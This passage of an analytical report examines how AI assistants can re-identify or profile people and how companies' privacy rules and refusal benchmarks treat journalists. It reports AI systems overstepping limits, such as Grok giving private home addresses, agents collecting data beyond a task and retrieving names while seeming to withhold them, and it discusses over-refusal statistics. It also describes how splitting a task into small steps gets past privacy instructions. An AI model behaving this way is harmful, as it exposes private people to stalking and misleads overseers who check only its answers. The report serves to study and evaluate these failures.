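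The experiments with interviews and peer reviews partly address the complaint that nobody has tested truly anonymous people. But the peer reviewers and the interviewed scientists were all researchers, who leave an unusually detailed public record of their work. Although the search of all 1,250 interviews also covered people in many other jobs, its overall figure of 4% doesn't show how often a model could identify an anonymous police officer, care worker or civil servant.

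### Whistleblowers, critics and covert official accounts

Whistleblowers are at greater risk of being identified than the average figures suggest. An employer looking for the author of an anonymous complaint usually has a short list of suspects, good reason to think the author is on it, and years of the suspects' emails to compare. Matching works best in those conditions. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was 90% when there were ten candidates. In another of Ko and colleagues' experiments, an agent correctly named a member of a group of no more than 12 people from their chat logs, after the researchers had removed names, email addresses and file paths.

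An employer also doesn't need much proof to deny someone a promotion. If the real author was a contractor who isn't on the list, the system may pick the employee whose writing is most similar to the anonymous text, and that person may never learn why they weren't promoted.

Reporters who publish a source's written statement in full give the source's employer a text to analyse. Paraphrasing the statement would hide the source's writing style, but the facts in it could still narrow the search, as in the example of the six people who knew about a skipped safety test.

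An agency such as ICE that wants to identify an anonymous government critic may have no list of suspects, so it would have to search a very large population and would make more mistakes. But it would no longer need a subpoena that a company could contest. The agency could also use a likely match to decide whom to investigate by other means, without disclosing how it chose that person.

The same ability could serve accountability. For example, a councillor might praise a developer on a local forum under a false name, then vote to approve the developer's plans. Revealing that the councillor owns the account would meet Douglas's test for justified exposure, because it would show official misconduct that voters have an interest in knowing about. The LinkedIn test closely resembles this search because both start with a known person and look for their hidden account.

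But most councillors don't have a secret account, so a broad search would mostly produce mistakes. With the rates in the earlier example, if five of 500 councillors had one, a search would find two or three of them and wrongly link about 15 councillors to accounts that belong to other people. Each mistake would falsely implicate an official and draw a reporter's attention to a private person's posts. A reporter would do better to search only when they already have a specific reason to suspect one councillor, and then to look for documents, witnesses or an admission before publishing.

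Reporters can also re-identify someone by accident. Ko and colleagues built small fictional datasets in which one person appeared in both a named table and an anonymous one. When a user asked only for ordinary analysis of the two tables, Claude 4.5 linked that person across them in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. A journalist who asks an assistant to compare a leaked file with a staff list could learn the name of a source who wanted to stay anonymous even to the newspaper.

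### What the researchers propose

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites should limit how quickly anyone can download user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures would make large searches harder but would do little to stop an employer with 50 suspects and its own email archive. They would also hinder journalists who need the same data to investigate covert influence campaigns.

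The researchers also want AI companies to monitor for re-identification and train models to refuse it, but they doubt that this will work because their system consists of tasks that each look like ordinary use, such as summarising, searching and ranking. Ko and colleagues did sharply reduce linking by adding a privacy instruction, though it somewhat hindered legitimate work. This protection also depends on whoever runs the model choosing to include the instruction.

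These researchers limited the harm from their own work to some extent. Li withheld the details of the method, and Lermen and colleagues did not release their agent, matching code or datasets. They also recommend testing whether AI agents could identify the people in a collection of text before publishing it. This is probably their most useful proposal, because the publisher can still remove an interview or hold it back at that stage.

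Individual writers have fewer options. Zhang and Zhang found that rewriting a text with advice from their agent made its author harder to identify, but they tested this only against their own fairly weak system. Desai and colleagues found that AI rewriting helped only partially against much stronger models. Rewriting also leaves most of the facts in place, and Lermen and colleagues' system relies mainly on facts. A whistleblower can remove dates, job titles and colleagues' names from a complaint, but a reporter may need those details to verify it.

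## What AI companies tell their assistants to do

Lermen and colleagues want AI companies to train models to refuse to re-identify people, though they doubt it will work. Large developers already have written rules on requests about people, some for the model and others for the customer. The rules differ on whether the answer should depend on what someone asks for, whom they ask about, or why they ask.

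OpenAI's rules are the most specific. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes a section on privacy with examples of good and bad answers (OpenAI, 2025). The company has since announced revisions in December 2025, August 2026 and October 2026. Neither OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* nor the copy of the latest note in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a change to the privacy section, but such notes leave out small edits.

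### A mayor's two phone numbers

In the 2025 section, OpenAI told models to refuse requests for private or sensitive facts about a person, "even if the information is available somewhere online". OpenAI was protecting practical obscurity, as the Supreme Court did in 1989. Public figures got less protection. A model should be able to provide information about them that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure", with citations where possible.

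In OpenAI's example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI counted a refusal on privacy grounds as a mistake. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline. It may ask why the user wants to get in touch, but only to suggest an official channel.

OpenAI treats people who sell services to the public much like the mayor's office. A user who asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, should get names and contact details, presumably because agents publish them to attract customers. The same probably applies to a therapist who works alone. OpenAI gave no example of someone whose office is also their home.

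In another OpenAI example, a user wants a business partnership with a company called Acme and asks for a list of everyone who works there, with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card details. The model should withhold the private details, even if they have leaked, and suggest a better way to approach the company. OpenAI rejects both a bare refusal and an answer in which the model starts collecting names from networking sites, guessing email addresses and looking up homes in property records. Its preferred reply doesn't mention names or work emails, so it is unclear whether a model could list Acme's managers for a reporter who wants to know who approved a contract.

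These examples are fairly easy, but accountability research often involves people who are harder to classify. The colonel in Reuters' Syrian investigation managed a medical budget, and few Syrians would have called him a public figure. The owner of a firm that wins a town's road contract may be unknown outside the town. Reporters examine such people because of what they did in their official or business roles.

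The harm test is also vague. When a newspaper reports that a deputy claimed 13 meals for one day, it harms the deputy. OpenAI probably meant harassment and physical danger, and a sensible model would apply the rule that way, but a cautious one could refuse to help with ordinary political reporting under the same wording.

### No exception for a good cause

The Spec ranks instructions by authority, and the privacy section is at the highest level, called root. Users, developers who build products on OpenAI's models, and even OpenAI's own system messages can't override a root rule. The restriction on system messages dates from September 2025, when OpenAI raised the top level above them. Before that, the two had equal authority.

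A newspaper that builds a research tool on an OpenAI model therefore can't switch off the privacy rule for its reporters. Reporters can't get around the rule by explaining their story either, because the Spec had no "good cause" exception for restricted content, a category that includes sensitive personal data. It barred models from supplying new material of this kind "even for seemingly legitimate research or analysis purposes". A reporter investigating a bribe should get the same answer about a contractor's home address as someone who gives no reason.

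This is much stricter than the Editors' Code, which has a public-interest exception. People gain little by inventing a purpose, but the strictness also hinders the unusual investigations in which a private detail is the evidence, such as one showing that a contractor's firm is registered at the mayor's home address.

Purpose can still affect the answer indirectly, because OpenAI also wrote that whether information is private "depends in part on context". A model could classify an address in a company register as a business address and provide it, even if somebody lives there. The rule is firm only once the model has classified the information, and the examples don't show how to classify such an address.

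### Material the user already has

OpenAI's rule is very different when the user supplies the information. If someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should make it. The model may also translate, summarise, classify or reformat what the user provides, as long as it adds no new private information. The user has to provide the content directly, as the model may not follow a link to fetch it.

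OpenAI reasoned that rearranging information the user already has adds little risk, and that many other tools can do the same job. It told models to assume that users have the right to share what they upload.

This permission is useful to reporters with leaked documents. A model can translate a security memo, list the officers who signed it and put its events in order, even though it would refuse to look up those officers' home addresses. Without the permission, a privacy rule could block much of newsrooms' work with AI. But the model would also process a stolen staff directory, or the memo of accused demonstrators that SJAC redacted. Someone with a list of private people could ask the model to sort it by neighbourhood. The permission doesn't override OpenAI's rules against helping with crimes, so the model should refuse if the user says they plan to threaten the people listed, but a user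 with such a plan has no reason to mention it.

The argument about added risk is convincing for one alumni directory. It is weaker for tens of thousands of photographed pages, where the people named are protected partly because nobody has time to read every page. It is also weaker when a user uploads anonymous complaints with a staff list, because the answer could reveal who wrote each complaint even though every fact came from the user's material. OpenAI told models not to infer missing parts of disallowed content, which may rule out linking complaints to their writers. The Spec had no example of such linking, even though Ko and colleagues found models doing it without being asked.

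### The October 2026 edition

OpenAI said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. It reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines, which include a ban on using the models for mass surveillance, had not changed.

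Mowshowitz found that OpenAI now explains its root rules with more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information and on obeying the law, and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz thinks this is a change for the worse. For requests about people, protecting private information and preventing physical harm usually lead to the same response, since exposing a home address may also endanger the person who lives there.

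The new edition also tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. This matters for search agents because they can split a job into parts. For example, an agent that may not compile employees' addresses shouldn't ask a second agent to do it.

OpenAI has also adopted Nissenbaum's term "contextual integrity". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the company's Model Spec now asks for it when a model draws on earlier conversations, stored memories, files or tool results. In OpenAI's example, a user who once told the model that she was pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

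The same rule could protect a journalist's source. A reporter might mention a whistleblower's name while planning an interview, then ask for a summary to send to the whole newsroom. A model that followed the rule would leave the name out. But the rule applies only to information the model already has, so it doesn't settle when a model should search for facts about a stranger.

Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The privacy examples from 2025 have the same weakness. A model needs little guidance on credit card numbers and would benefit more from guidance on harder cases, such as information about a mayor's brother-in-law.

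### Anthropic's weighing of values

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to make biological weapons, but looking people up isn't on it. Claude should weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance along with other values, such as access to information.

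Because Claude usually can't verify who is asking, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best overall. Suppose 1,000 people ask where a named woman lives, and 990 of them are old friends, relatives or delivery drivers. A refusal would inconvenience them, but most could reach her another way. An answer could help one of the other ten kill her, so Claude should refuse all 1,000. If 1,000 people instead ask which companies a council leader owns, hardly any of them could do serious harm with the answer, so Claude should help them all, including those who dislike the leader.

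Under this approach, a stated reason can count for or against a request. A user who provides the contract, the company filing and a sensible question about both makes an innocent purpose more likely, though a liar could provide the same material. If a user expresses hatred of the person, Claude has a reason to refuse something it would otherwise do. The approach can handle the case of the firm registered at the mayor's house better than a fixed rule can, but it is less predictable, so a reporter may not know in advance whether Claude will help.

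Anthropic's usage policy, which binds its customers, is stricter. The version that took effect in September 2025 prohibits collecting private information, such as non-public contact details, without permission, and tracking people's location or communications without their consent. Read literally, the tracking rule would stop a reporter from reconstructing a minister's trips on a donor's jet unless the minister agreed. The Berkeley Protocol's consent rule has the same flaw.

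Anthropic can adjust its restrictions in contracts with selected government customers. When it announced this arrangement in 2024, it gave lawful foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a use it could allow, and kept its ban on domestic surveillance. Its published policy has no similar arrangement for newsrooms, so a reporter investigating an intelligence agency has to rely on Claude's judgement.

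### Google, xAI and Meta

Google comes closest to giving journalists an exception. The December 2024 version of its prohibited use policy for generative AI bars users from tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and from using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. But Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. This resembles the Editors' Code, except that Google decides whether an exception applies, and a reporter can't easily find out beforehand what it will decide.

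xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy prohibits users from violating anyone's privacy or right of publicity, and leaves most of the detail to the law. It offers little guidance on requests like the one in Minneapolis, where users asked Grok to reveal a masked agent's face and it generated a fictitious one, because the picture revealed no private information about the agent and the request didn't mention the men the picture harmed.

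Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama 4 models prohibits collecting, disclosing or inferring private or sensitive information about individuals, including their identity and health, unless the user has a legal right to do so. In Europe, a journalist could therefore cite the national exemptions that Article 85 requires. The law often lets government agencies collect information that citizens can't, so a test based on legality is likely to favour the agencies.

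| Rules | Who is protected | What information | Does purpose count? | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Everyone, but public figures less | Private or sensitive facts, even if they are online | Not once a fact counts as private | Material the user supplies; none for journalism or governments |
| Anthropic's constitution | Everyone, as one value among several | No fixed list | Yes, for or against a request | Decided case by case |
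| Anthropic's usage policy | People who have not consented | Non-public contact details, location, communications and biometrics | Not generally | Contracts with selected government customers |
| Google's prohibited use policy | People who have not consented | Personal data, biometrics and monitoring | Yes, through exceptions | Documentary work or substantial public benefit |
| xAI's acceptable use policy | Anyone whose privacy a user violates | No fixed list | Where the law makes it relevant | None specific to journalism or governments |
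| Meta's Llama 4 policy | All individuals | Private or sensitive facts, including identity and health | Where the law makes it relevant | Users with a legal right to the information |

A written rule also shows only what a company intends its assistant to do. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Researchers have to measure refusals to find out how closely any assistant follows its rules.

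### Information, target or purpose

A rule based on the type of information is the easiest to apply. A model can recognise a request for a home address without knowing anything about the user, and lying about the purpose doesn't change what the user asked for. The rule's weakness is that details that each seem harmless, such as someone's employer, gym and usual train, can together show a stalker where to wait. OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid customers to aggregate or profile people's private information without authorisation, but a model that checks one question at a time may never detect that a user is building a profile.

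Judging a request by its target suits accountability research better. It lets a model discuss an official's contracts, votes and expenses in detail while saying much less about the official's neighbours. But the model has to know who someone is before it can decide how much to reveal, and it can't know that when the user is asking it to identify an anonymous account. The account could belong to a councillor praising a developer or a clerk reporting one. Roles can also change during an inquiry. The mayor's brother-in-law counts as a private person until a company filing shows that he owns the road contractor, and a model that refuses to discuss private people may never find the filing.

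The clearest difference between a reporter and a stalker who want the same record is their purpose. Editors and courts therefore consider purpose, and the Dutch doxxing offence depends on it. But a model can't check a stated purpose, so giving it much weight would favor skilled liars over honest people who don't think to explain themselves, including citizens who have never heard of a public-interest test.

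A combination would work better than any one of these. A model could withhold a short list of details from everyone, such as home addresses and personal phone numbers, and judge other requests by whether they concern someone's conduct in a role. It could use the stated purpose to leave out details the user doesn't need. Evidence of hostile intent would still be a reason to refuse. This would occasionally deny a reporter an address needed for a story, but the reporter could get it from the register.

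### Models that run elsewhere

OpenAI allows its models to reformat private information that users supply. In explaining this rule, it noted that a model will often lack enough context to detect abuse. Instead of relying on the model's judgement, the company could block particular requests, watch for unusual activity and respond to reports. The rule is much easier to defend if the company takes those precautions.

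When people download a model and run it themselves, the company that made it can't see their requests or close an abuser's account. In August 2025, OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run and customise models on their own infrastructure. These models may still refuse some requests because of their training, but anyone who downloads them can retrain them. Meta has the same problem enforcing its policy on private information. It can enforce its licence against someone who uses Llama to compile a list of private people, but it has to learn about the list first, and Meta gets no record of it when the model runs on that person's own computer.

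## Can assistants tell the two uses apart?

An assistant's refusal rate on requests to look someone up doesn't by itself show whether it can distinguish accountability research from doxxing, because a program that refused every request about a person would get a perfect score. Researchers also have to count over-refusals, which are refusals of requests that the assistant's own rules permit. Most published tests count only over-refusals or only failures to refuse, and the tests that count both use requests quite unlike those a reporter would make.

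### Refusals that stop when the search starts

Chen and colleagues asked AI systems to profile 30 people who had agreed to take part, all first authors at a recent computer science conference. Each system started with a person's full name and main affiliation. The researchers tested the models with and without web search, in commercial "deep research" products that search for longer, and inside their own agent, which divides the job into small steps. The percentages below are the share of the 30 requests that each system refused, and a dash marks a test that wasn't run.

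| Model | No search | Search | Search and reasoning | Deep research product | The researchers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | – | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | – | 30% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek (V3, or R1 for reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | – | – | 3% |

The models refused most often without search, when at most 7% of the facts they gave were correct, so their refusals protected almost nobody. With search, GPT-4o got 71% of its facts right and refused no requests. Whether a model refuses can also depend heavily on the product built around it. Gemini refused every request in Google's deep research tool and none with ordinary search and reasoning. All of these models are now old, and their successors may behave differently.

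The researchers' own agent produced by far the fullest profiles. Chen and colleagues summarise it as over 90% accurate, taking under 10 minutes and costing under $3 a person, but those figures come from different models. With Gemini, the agent reported about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, for less than $3, but it took 21 minutes. With GPT-4o, it reported 70 facts, 92% of them correct, in just over five minutes. Human experts needed 18 minutes to find 15 facts, all correct. A typical Gemini profile would therefore contain six or seven false statements among about 89 true ones, and a reader who had confirmed the first dozen would have little reason to doubt the rest.

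Researchers are easier to profile than most people, so Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked their own profiles. The agent, now running on GPT-4.1, refused none of the requests, and 92% of the facts it reported were right. It worked out one volunteer's weekly travel routine and the location of the family home from posts that seemed harmless on their own.

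Chen and colleagues also tried instructing the models to refuse privacy-related tasks as a defence. The instruction blocked 7% of GPT-4o's reasoning steps and nothing else. Each step in the agent's work was a routine office task, such as rating a search result for relevance or extracting facts from a page. These tasks look much the same whether the page is about a government minister or a private individual.

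This study included no requests that an assistant clearly ought to accept, so it measured only refusal. Google's tool refused all 30 requests. It may have been protecting private people, or it may equally refuse any request for a person's background, including one from a reporter asking about a minister's companies or from someone checking what strangers could learn about them.

### Asking for an address

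In December 2025, the technology site Futurism tested Grok with a much blunter request. Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that the site gave the free web version the names of 33 people who weren't public figures and asked for their addresses. Grok flatly refused only once. It immediately gave a correct, current home address for ten people, an old home address for seven and a work address for four. In a dozen cases it returned details of other people, often with similar names, so someone looking for a former partner could have gone to a stranger's home.

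ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests, citing privacy. These refusals are reassuring about the simplest kind of misuse, but they are hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that several assistants would profile a named person as soon as they could search. The two tests may have used different versions of the models. Another likely explanation is that an assistant can easily recognise a request for an address, but a user can ask for someone's background without mentioning the sensitive details that the answer may contain.

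Sherman's *Dear Chatbots* (2026), written for the privacy organisation EPIC, connects Grok's answers to data brokers. Harrison Dupré points out that people-search databases already hold many of these addresses but are crowded and hard to use. Grok combined these databases with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. A chatbot can therefore make someone easy to find even when everything it finds was already for sale.

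Futurism's test also measured only refusals. It shows that Grok failed to protect private people and that three competitors did better, at least with simple requests. Futurism didn't ask the competitors accountability questions, such as whether a contractor's registered office was the mayor's house, so the test can't show whether they would have refused those too.

### Names that an agent finds and withholds

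A refusal is usually easy to recognise in a chatbot's answer, but a search agent's answer is only the last part of a long record of searches and pages. *AgentDoxx* compares the two, using 822 synthetic interviews about people's work. The researchers based each one on a real person who had volunteered their identity in a Reddit question-and-answer forum, so they knew whom it described. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then told the models to identify the interviewee.

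They tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as search on or off. The best five identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees. These figures don't apply to the general population, because everyone in the test had described themselves publicly online.

The researchers then added an instruction not to identify anyone, and ran 12 configurations on a sample of 143 interviews. At least one configuration had already solved each interview, so average accuracy without the instruction was high, at 75.1%. The instruction cut it to 21.6%, a larger drop than the researchers achieved by editing the interviews. Masking the remaining names of places and organisations, for example, only reduced accuracy to 62.0%.

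The instruction looks like a weaker safeguard in the search records than in the answers alone, where it seems to work fairly well. The 12 configurations produced 1,716 answers, of which 989 withheld the name. In 37% of those, the agent had already retrieved the person's name. In 58% of the 989, the answer still described the person, with details such as their occupation, research field and employer. One answer had a notice in place of the name saying it was withheld, but included enough about the person's specialism and institutions for a reader to look them up.

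Under the privacy instruction, neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting correctly named any interviewee. But Gemini had retrieved the right name in 62% of the interviews and usually went on to describe the evidence, while GPT-5.6 Terra had retrieved it in 18% and usually returned nothing. A company that checked only the answers would rate the two models' privacy protection as equal.

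The difference matters because whoever runs the agent can often read the names in its search record, and another program may receive that record as input. A newspaper could tell an agent to summarise leaked complaints without naming the people who wrote them. If the agent searched for those people anyway, their names would be in the newspaper's logs, where a colleague could find them or a court could demand them.

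The other 727 answers named somebody despite the instruction. At 21.6% accuracy, about 370 of the 1,716 answers included the right person, so roughly 357 named only people who had nothing to do with the interview. Under a test that measures only correct identifications, those 357 would count as successful protection, although each one attributes the interviewee's words to the wrong person.

The instruction in *AgentDoxx* worked much better than the one in Chen and colleagues' study. The studies used different models, wording and tasks. In *AgentDoxx*, the user openly asked for an identity, which the instruction prohibited in almost the same words. In Chen and colleagues' study, no single step of the agent's work resembled what the models were supposed to refuse. Such an instruction is therefore most useful against people who openly state their aim.

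### Collecting more than a task needs

Agents also pick up personal information when nobody has asked for it. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,182 ordinary tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and government, using invented records. Every task could be completed without accessing sensitive information it didn't require. In one, a hospital assistant needed two laboratory results. It could request only those two fields or the whole patient record, which also included a national identity number and home address.

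All ten models collected information outside the task, from 7% of cases for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Because a model that refused every task would have scored zero, Zhang and colleagues also calculated the rate among completed tasks only. It was slightly higher for every model. Models that completed more tasks generally collected more unnecessary information. GPT-5.1 was a partial exception, completing 86% of tasks and over-collecting in 21%, so a capable agent doesn't have to be the most intrusive one.

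Zhang and colleagues told five of the models to avoid unnecessary personal data. The rate fell from 21% to 12% for GPT-5.1 and from 48% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it stayed above half its original level in all five. Confidentiality warnings inside the records were even less reliable. When the researchers questioned the models after each task, five of the ten disclosed protected information noticeably more often in cases with a warning than in cases without one. The warnings may not have caused this, because the cases with warnings also differed in other ways.

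PrivacyPeek had no malicious users, so it measured whether an agent stays within its task, not whether it can recognise a bad purpose. Staying within the task is still important for accountability research. If a reporter asks an agent who signed a contract, the agent might open the signatory's entire personnel file. The newsroom would then hold details of the signatory's medical leave and home address, although the finding concerned only official conduct. This would break the Berkeley Protocol's rule on collecting only what an investigation needs, even if the newsroom published none of it.

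Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting what the tools can return, so that protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves. A newsroom could do this by giving its agent a database of contracts and company filings with home addresses removed. But Zhang and colleagues used tasks with a boundary fixed in advance, whereas people's roles can change during an investigation. A reporter would need a way to widen the search when that happens, preferably one that records the reason.

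### What a low refusal rate can hide

Anthropic's system cards are among the few published sources that report both how often a model responds harmfully and how often it refuses benign requests. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, on harmful requests and on benign requests about sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without any product instructions, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. On the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, it gave a harmless response to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the benign ones.

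Older models were a little more cautious. Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, refused 0.59% of benign requests without product instructions and 1.54% on the website. Anthropic reports that the increase in refusals over the previous Sonnet model was concentrated in questions about explosives, such as safety procedures. These low rates are good evidence that current assistants don't refuse everything that sounds sensitive.

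These figures are much less informative about journalists. Anthropic combines all 16 areas in each figure, so a model could have a low overall refusal rate and still refuse many requests in one area. If each area had the same number of benign requests and every refusal on the website fell in a single area, an overall rate of 0.34% would mean a rate of about 5.4% in that area. The benign requests also aren't matched to the harmful ones. A model might do well because the harmful requests are worded more suspiciously, which would not help it with a stalker who writes like a reporter.

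Anthropic's multi-turn tests deal with surveillance directly. Its policy experts describe a user with a goal and tactics, another Claude model plays that user, and graders check whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. When a simulated user asked for a scheme for profiling people, Sonnet 5 built one but declined to apply it to social media posts. Stopping there was sensible, although a user could apply the finished scheme with another model.

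In the September results, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic assessed together with Fable 5.1, did worse on tracking and surveillance than its predecessor when tested without product instructions. Across all the areas, reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Both are serious weaknesses when someone builds a profile gradually. But the simulated users in these conversations are all working towards something harmful, so the scores don't measure how the model treats an honest reporter who asks ten increasingly detailed questions about a contractor.

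The evidence that assistants refuse journalists is also weak. None of these studies gave an assistant a reporter's requests and counted the refusals. A reporter's complaint would show that an assistant refused, but only a comparison with similar requests would show whether it was being unreasonable or applying a rule consistently.

### When most requests are harmless

Even an accurate filter can flag far more honest users than dangerous ones, because most people who look someone up mean no harm. Suppose 1% of 100,000 requests about people are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 900 harmful requests and 4,950 harmless ones.

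| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate requests | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The filter catches 90% of harmful requests, but only 900 of its 5,850 flags, or about 15%, are correct. It flags between five and six legitimate requests for each harmful one it catches.

Reducing false flags helps a great deal. If a filter matched Fable 5.1's results on the website, it would catch about 995 of the 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 337 of the others, for a precision of 75%. A filter is unlikely to do this well in practice, because those results cover many subjects besides people, and a real user's request for information about a neighbour or a councillor may be much harder to classify than a labelled test question.

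False flags are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Accountability researchers ask about named people, their money, their relatives and sometimes their property, and a stalker may ask about the same things. Suppose 2,000 of the 99,000 legitimate requests come from such researchers and the filter flags 40% of them, or 800. If it flags 4.3% of the other 97,000, the overall rate is still 5%. The company would report that it rarely obstructs honest users, even though the assistant refused 40% of the researchers' requests.

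How much these errors matter depends on what happens after a flag. If the assistant answers the question but leaves out a home address, most of the 4,950 people still get what they needed. If it refuses the whole request, a reporter may lose a day's work, and if the company closes the account, the reporter may lose an investigation. Precision of 15% is high enough to justify leaving out an address but much too low to justify closing an account. Refusing the whole request makes sense only when the possible harm is severe, as when someone asks where a particular woman sleeps.

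### Tests that use pairs

Testing whether a model can make a distinction requires pairs of cases that differ only on that point. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,026 such pairs, built from photographs using the theory of contextual integrity. In each pair, sharing the same picture is appropriate in one situation and inappropriate in the other. For example, it would be appropriate for an event photographer to send a picture of someone in traditional dress at a festival to a cultural archivist documenting a public event, but not to an employer screening job applicants.

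When the researchers asked GPT-5 whether sharing was appropriate, it answered correctly about 90% of the time, even in the most detailed version of the cases. When it acted as an assistant with email and messaging tools, it shared the picture in 92.0% of the appropriate cases and 56.9% of the inappropriate ones. The model could usually identify the right norm but often didn't follow it when it had a task to finish.

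The difference between those two percentages is a better measure than either alone. An assistant that ignored the context would share equally often in both situations, and the difference would be zero.

| Model and instructions | Shared when appropriate | Shared when inappropriate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.0% | 56.9% | 35.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 90.4% | 7.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 97.3% | 82.1% | 15.2 |
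| Mistral Large 3, told to reason before sharing | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.8 |
| Mistral Large 3, told to check privacy norms | 92.0% | 29.6% | 62.4 |

Telling Mistral's model to reason before sharing cut inappropriate sharing from 82.1% to 8.6%. But the model also almost stopped sharing pictures even when it should have shared them, and it distinguished the two situations less well than before. A test that measured only refusals would show only the improvement. An instruction to check whether sharing fitted the norms of the situation worked far better, preventing most inappropriate sharing with little loss of appropriate sharing.

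This is evidence that a model can act on context if someone tells it to, but it has limits. GPT-4o helped write the cases and judged the results. People checked only 50 of the stories, and agreed with the automated judgement of appropriateness in 92% of them. The cases also concern a user's own files, and the model receives a truthful description of who will get the picture and why. An assistant that looks up strangers has only the user's word for who will get the information and why.

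Ko and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of a stated purpose. Their agents already linked people to anonymous records during ordinary analysis, and did so more often when the user explicitly asked to re-identify someone. The rate would have fallen if the agents had treated the request as a warning, but they treated it as a clearer description of the task.

| Test | Legitimate requests included? | What it measures |
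|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No | Refusal to profile a named person |
| Harrison Dupré | No | Refusal to give a private person's address |
| *AgentDoxx* | No | Refusal to identify, and what the agent finds anyway |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, only legitimate ones | Whether an agent collects more than a task needs |
| Anthropic, single requests | Yes, but not matched | Refusal and over-refusal across many subjects |
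| Anthropic, long conversations | No | Whether a model keeps to its limits under pressure |
| Wang and Zhang | Yes, in matched pairs | The distinction, for sharing a user's pictures |
| Ko and colleagues | Partly, through ordinary analysis | The effect of an explicit request to re-identify |

Only Wang and Zhang's test directly measures whether assistants can tell the two uses apart, though in a different setting. Anthropic's single-request tests measure something close to this, but surveillance is only one of many subjects they cover. The other tests can show that an assistant is dangerous or intrusive, but not that it is both safe for private people and useful to reporters.

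### A paired test for accountability research

A suitable test would give an assistant the same job twice and change only the target. For example, a user might ask who owns a firm, whether the owner is related to a second person, and whether the two share an address. In one version, the firm has won a town's road contract and the second person is the mayor. In the other, the firm is a one-woman dog-grooming business and the second person is the groomer's sister, so a match would reveal where the groomer is staying. The wording, the number of searches and the types of record would be the same in both.

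Another set of pairs would keep the target and change the purpose. The user would ask about the road contractor both times, once to check for a conflict of interest and once after writing that the owner deserves a visit at night. A third version would give no reason, because many honest users don't give one.

The test should use only fictional people and records. That would avoid exposing anyone and let the researchers publish it without supplying a list of targets. *AgentDoxx* used real people's details, and its researchers have withheld the interviews and answers to prevent misuse, which makes their work harder to check.

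The score should depend on getting both halves of a pair right. In the table below, four imaginary assistants each face 100 pairs.

| Assistant | Helps with the legitimate request | Helps with the harmful request | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps everyone | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Decides by tossing a coin | 50 | 50 | About 25 |
| Responds to the target or purpose | 90 | 20 | About 72 |

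The first assistant would rank highest on a test of only harmful requests, and the second would do better on a test of only legitimate ones. Both score zero when the requests are paired, and a company can't improve its score just by making its assistant more cautious or more willing to help.

Graders also need to define "helps" carefully. An assistant that reports that the contractor and the mayor share an address, without printing it, has fully answered the legitimate question. Graders should therefore record which facts an answer contains, whether they are correct, and what the agent collected while producing it. An assistant that refused to discuss the dog groomer but had already found her sister's address would lose marks, as Gemini would have in *AgentDoxx*.

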